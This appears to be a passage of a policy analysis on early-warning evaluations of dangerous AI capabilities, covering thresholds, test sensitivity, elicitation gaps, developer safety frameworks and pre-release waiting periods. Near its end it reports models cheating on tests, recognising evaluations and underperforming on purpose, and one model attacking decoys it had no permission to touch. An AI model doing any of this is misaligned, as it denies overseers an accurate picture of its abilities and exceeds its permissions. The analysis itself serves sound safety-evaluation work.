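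The choice of measure matters far more. Cheng and colleagues also tested how much money models could steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. For Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the amount doubled every 0.7 months. At that rate, a threshold that gives 4.7 months' warning would be at about 1% of the dangerous amount. Evaluators therefore can't tell how much warning a threshold at half the dangerous level gives unless they specify the measure and its doubling time.

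### When a model jumps past the threshold

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, reaching eight hours would take about 23 months, or 18 if the best model at the time already had twice Sonnet 4.5's time horizon. By May 2026, eight months later, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

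AISI doesn't yet know whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, setting the threshold at half the dangerous length and testing every three months does not guarantee any warning. AISI's tests have also nearly reached their limit, since a test that the best models almost always pass cannot measure how much further their ability goes.

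A threshold gives a warning only if evaluators test some version of a model that scores between the threshold and the dangerous level. In ExploitGym, a test with 898 known flaws and a two-hour limit, Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw 15 times and Mythos Preview 157 times. If the threshold had been 50 and the dangerous level 100, an evaluator who tested only those two models would have had no warning.

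Suppose each version that a developer tests scores ten times as high as the one before, and the dangerous level is equally likely to fall anywhere between the two scores on a logarithmic scale. The earlier version then has about a 30% chance of reaching at least half the dangerous level. To be sure of a warning before a tenfold jump, the evaluator would have to set the threshold at a tenth of the dangerous level. Testing intermediate versions during training is better because it makes the jumps between tests smaller.

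### Forecasting from simpler tasks

Models seem to acquire some skills before the dangerous one. ExploitBench divides exploit-writing into 16 abilities at five levels. Every model that Cheng and colleagues tested could at least reach or trigger the software flaws. Only models since Opus 4.6 made progress on the next stage, building the parts of an exploit inside the sandbox, a walled-off area of the program's memory. Only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the sandbox.

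Progress inside the sandbox would have been a late warning sign. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month its staff began using Mythos Preview. Unless testers had noticed this progress while Opus 4.6 was still in training, they would have had a few weeks' warning at most. They also had no public exploit benchmark hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) expect that testing for a simpler skill will sometimes fail to warn of a dangerous one in time. The dangerous skill may follow the simpler one before the next test, or a single advance may produce both at once. They conclude that evaluators cannot reliably forecast what future models will do.

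The simpler skill can also appear without the dangerous one. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the practical work. An evaluator who treated protocol-writing as proof that novices could do the work would probably have raised a false alarm. Success at protocol-writing is still a reason to start cheap preparations and run a laboratory trial.

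### How sensitive the tests must be

The threshold calculation assumes that a test always finds an ability the model has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when tests can miss it. They put all dangers on a single scale and give the tests at each level a sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which they detect a model that has reached that level. Tests never raise false alarms, and evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate of the danger. If an AI model has reached level y and the threshold is y*, the chance that evaluators have noticed the crossing is, for a constant r,

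1 − e^(−r(y − y*)).

The chance of detecting a dangerous capability is zero at the moment an AI model crosses the danger threshold. It grows only as the model moves further past the threshold, because more tests can then detect the capability.

Bova and colleagues assume that a given amount of effort adds about the same sensitivity at any level, so evaluators can move staff from easy tests to harder ones with predictable results. They also assume that repeating an unchanged test gives the same result. If so, frequent testing gets results sooner but doesn't make up for tests that miss dangerous capabilities.

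In their simulations the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and AI models gain one level per time step.

| Tests | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| A quarter as sensitive at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitive up to level 6, weak above it | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
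| A quarter as sensitive up to level 6, weak above it | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it excludes the 40% of crossings that nobody notices. If evaluators set the threshold above level 6, where the tests are weak, they miss more than 80% of crossings. Testing only for the most severe dangers doesn't help either, because the average delay grows by about one step when the tests are weak up to level 6 and sensitive above it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and harder ones.

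These sensitivities are invented, but they can show how much of a safety margin imperfect tests use up. Suppose one level is one doubling of task length, which takes 4.7 months, and evaluators test continuously. If the threshold is half the dangerous length, evaluators have three months to notice the crossing and still leave 1.7 months for the response. They would notice in time 72% of the time with the sensitive tests (r = 2) and 27% of the time with the weaker ones (r = 0.5).

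For a 90% chance, the threshold would have to drop to about 35% of the dangerous length with the sensitive tests and 3% with the weaker ones. If the dangerous task takes an expert 12 hours, 3% is 23 minutes, not much longer than the tasks Sonnet 4.5 could manage in 2025. A threshold that nearly every current model crosses is no use as a warning, so evaluators with weak tests need to improve them first.

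The assumption about effort is probably too optimistic for hacking. Axios reports that a client asked the testing company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At those prices, the flaws alone for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million. Once software makers or researchers disclose the flaws, later models may learn the answers in training.

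### Why a low score proves little

A model that fails a dangerous task in testing may only have lacked the right tools or instructions, or enough attempts. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that tests can show the least a model can do but never the most. In one test on a common type of memory flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the cases. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better working method, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

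On AISI's trend, a method that doubles the length of task a model can do equals 4.7 months of progress. If a tester overlooks such a method, a warning set at half the dangerous level leaves no margin. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says this understates what they can do. That limit is sensible for tracking a trend but unsuitable for deciding whether a model is safe. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of a large error low.

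Evaluating for misuse is easier than finding everything a model can do, because evaluators only have to find what attackers could get out of it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if testers can use a version without safeguards and attackers cannot, but they doubt that current tests achieve it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers have the same access as the testers and unlimited time, so an open-weight developer needs a wider margin before release.

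Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

Chan also says that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. A model that recognised a test could do badly on purpose, which would delay detection. Behaviour tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an exercise with decoys that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of tests and its successor, Astra, in none. Astra may be better behaved, but a model that recognised the decoys would get the same score. Evaluators can check for this by comparing results on obvious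 tests with those on tasks that closely resemble ordinary use.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

In August 2026 OpenAI acted over Astra's hacking ability before it had proof, as it had with biology a year earlier. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

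| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level | 0 |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra has reached it | 25 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra with safeguards | 27 |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its first judgement of Astra's cyber capabilities after a few days of tests and announced it the next day. It then tightened security, paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard, and trained the model to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had waited for its later, firmer conclusion, it would have had two days to take these steps before release, or would have had to delay.

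OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release 27 days after the warning. That was enough time to improve one model's safeguards, but it is only about half of the 52 days that the six-month response needs before release, and less than the 43 days a typical organisation takes to finish installing a patch. Defenders had at least known since April, from Mythos Preview, that models with this kind of ability were coming.

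### What developers promise

The frameworks now in force give little detail on how often developers will test for a dangerous capability or how wide a margin they will keep.

| Developer | Promise about timing | Promise about the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report on risks every three to six months | Says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold |
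| OpenAI | Tests before deployment | "Appropriate safety margins" |
| Google DeepMind | "Regular" tests, in an earlier version | Safeguards before a model reaches the critical level |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets deadlines for reports, but the company can meet them without testing at any particular interval. Each report covers models in use up to 30 days before publication, so a model that Anthropic starts using just after that cut-off could go unreported for up to seven months. Anthropic promises an earlier analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research, and another when it releases a significantly more capable model to the public. Neither rule guarantees early warning of a hacking capability, which isn't among the policy's four main thresholds.

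Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more specific. Besides the three-month interval, the first version mentioned a six-fold buffer, meaning that tests should leave room for a large increase in training before the next round. Anthropic later conceded that its methods could not confidently predict such a buffer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now says it cannot promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone, because less careful competitors would set the pace of development. It was honest to drop a number it could not support, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check.

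OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Both are good practice, but neither commits OpenAI to a particular number of months of warning. OpenAI could keep its promise to test before deployment by testing the day before release, which would give defenders one day, though it did better than that with Astra.

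OpenAI has since proposed an earlier checkpoint. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. If the documentation included tests for dangerous capabilities, developers could detect those capabilities weeks or months earlier. In November OpenAI also began a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that brings outside assessors into its offices. This could ease the shortage of time and access, though the assessors are mainly examining the models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring.

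Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, relies on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) calls early-warning evaluations the core of its risk assessment and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* described an "alert threshold" for this purpose, and testing before and during training where appropriate. Of the three documents, it comes closest to setting a true early-warning threshold. But testing "regularly" could mean every month or every year. On AISI's trend, going from monthly to yearly tests would lower the necessary threshold from 67% to 13% of the dangerous level.

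### Access and waiting periods before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A four-week evaluation would take up 28 of those days. In November, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

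The table applies both periods to a response that takes six months, with open-weight models following four to seven months after the release. It assumes testing starts on the first day and the developer does not release the model until the period ends.

| Period before release | Days left after a four-week evaluation | Chance that the response finishes before misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | 36% |
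| 60 days | 32 | 68% |
| 80 days | 52 | 90% |
| 90 days | 62 | 100% |

Thirty days is too short for this response. Even if the government had the result on the first day, the chance of completing the response in time would be 66%. Thirty days is long enough to retrain a safeguard or to find out whether rival models have the same ability. A 90% chance requires 80 days, which falls within Amodei's range, so a law that allowed 60 days would fall short, while one that required 90 would be enough.

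However, Amodei's wait applies to using a model to develop AI, so a company might still release the model to the public during the wait. Legislators who also want time for patching would have to apply the wait to release. Even then, a delay helps only against attackers who depend on the release, such as those who copy the model's answers, and not against a foreign developer approaching the same ability independently.

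No waiting period of this length is enough for defences that take years, such as a new kind of DNA screening.

### A checklist for judging an evaluation programme

| What to check | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| The developer has written down the dangerous level, the warning defenders need and the threshold that follows from them | After a high score, staff debate what it means |
| Test results arrive before internal use begins | Employees are already using a version that nobody has finished testing |
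| The threshold reflects the latest doubling time and the real interval between tests | Two models in a row beat the trend and the threshold stays where it was |
| Testers examine enough versions to catch a jump | A model passes the threshold and the dangerous level in the same test |
| The hardest tasks are still too hard for the best models | Leading models score close to 100% |
| Testers get at least as much out of a model as attackers could | Outsiders with better tools soon get much higher scores from the same model |
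| Outside testers have weeks and sufficient access | They reach their usage limits or the release date before they finish |
| Testers check whether models recognise tests | A model does better in ordinary use than in its evaluation |
| Crossing the threshold starts a response that the developer agreed in advance | The developer raises the threshold, or orders another test and does nothing else |
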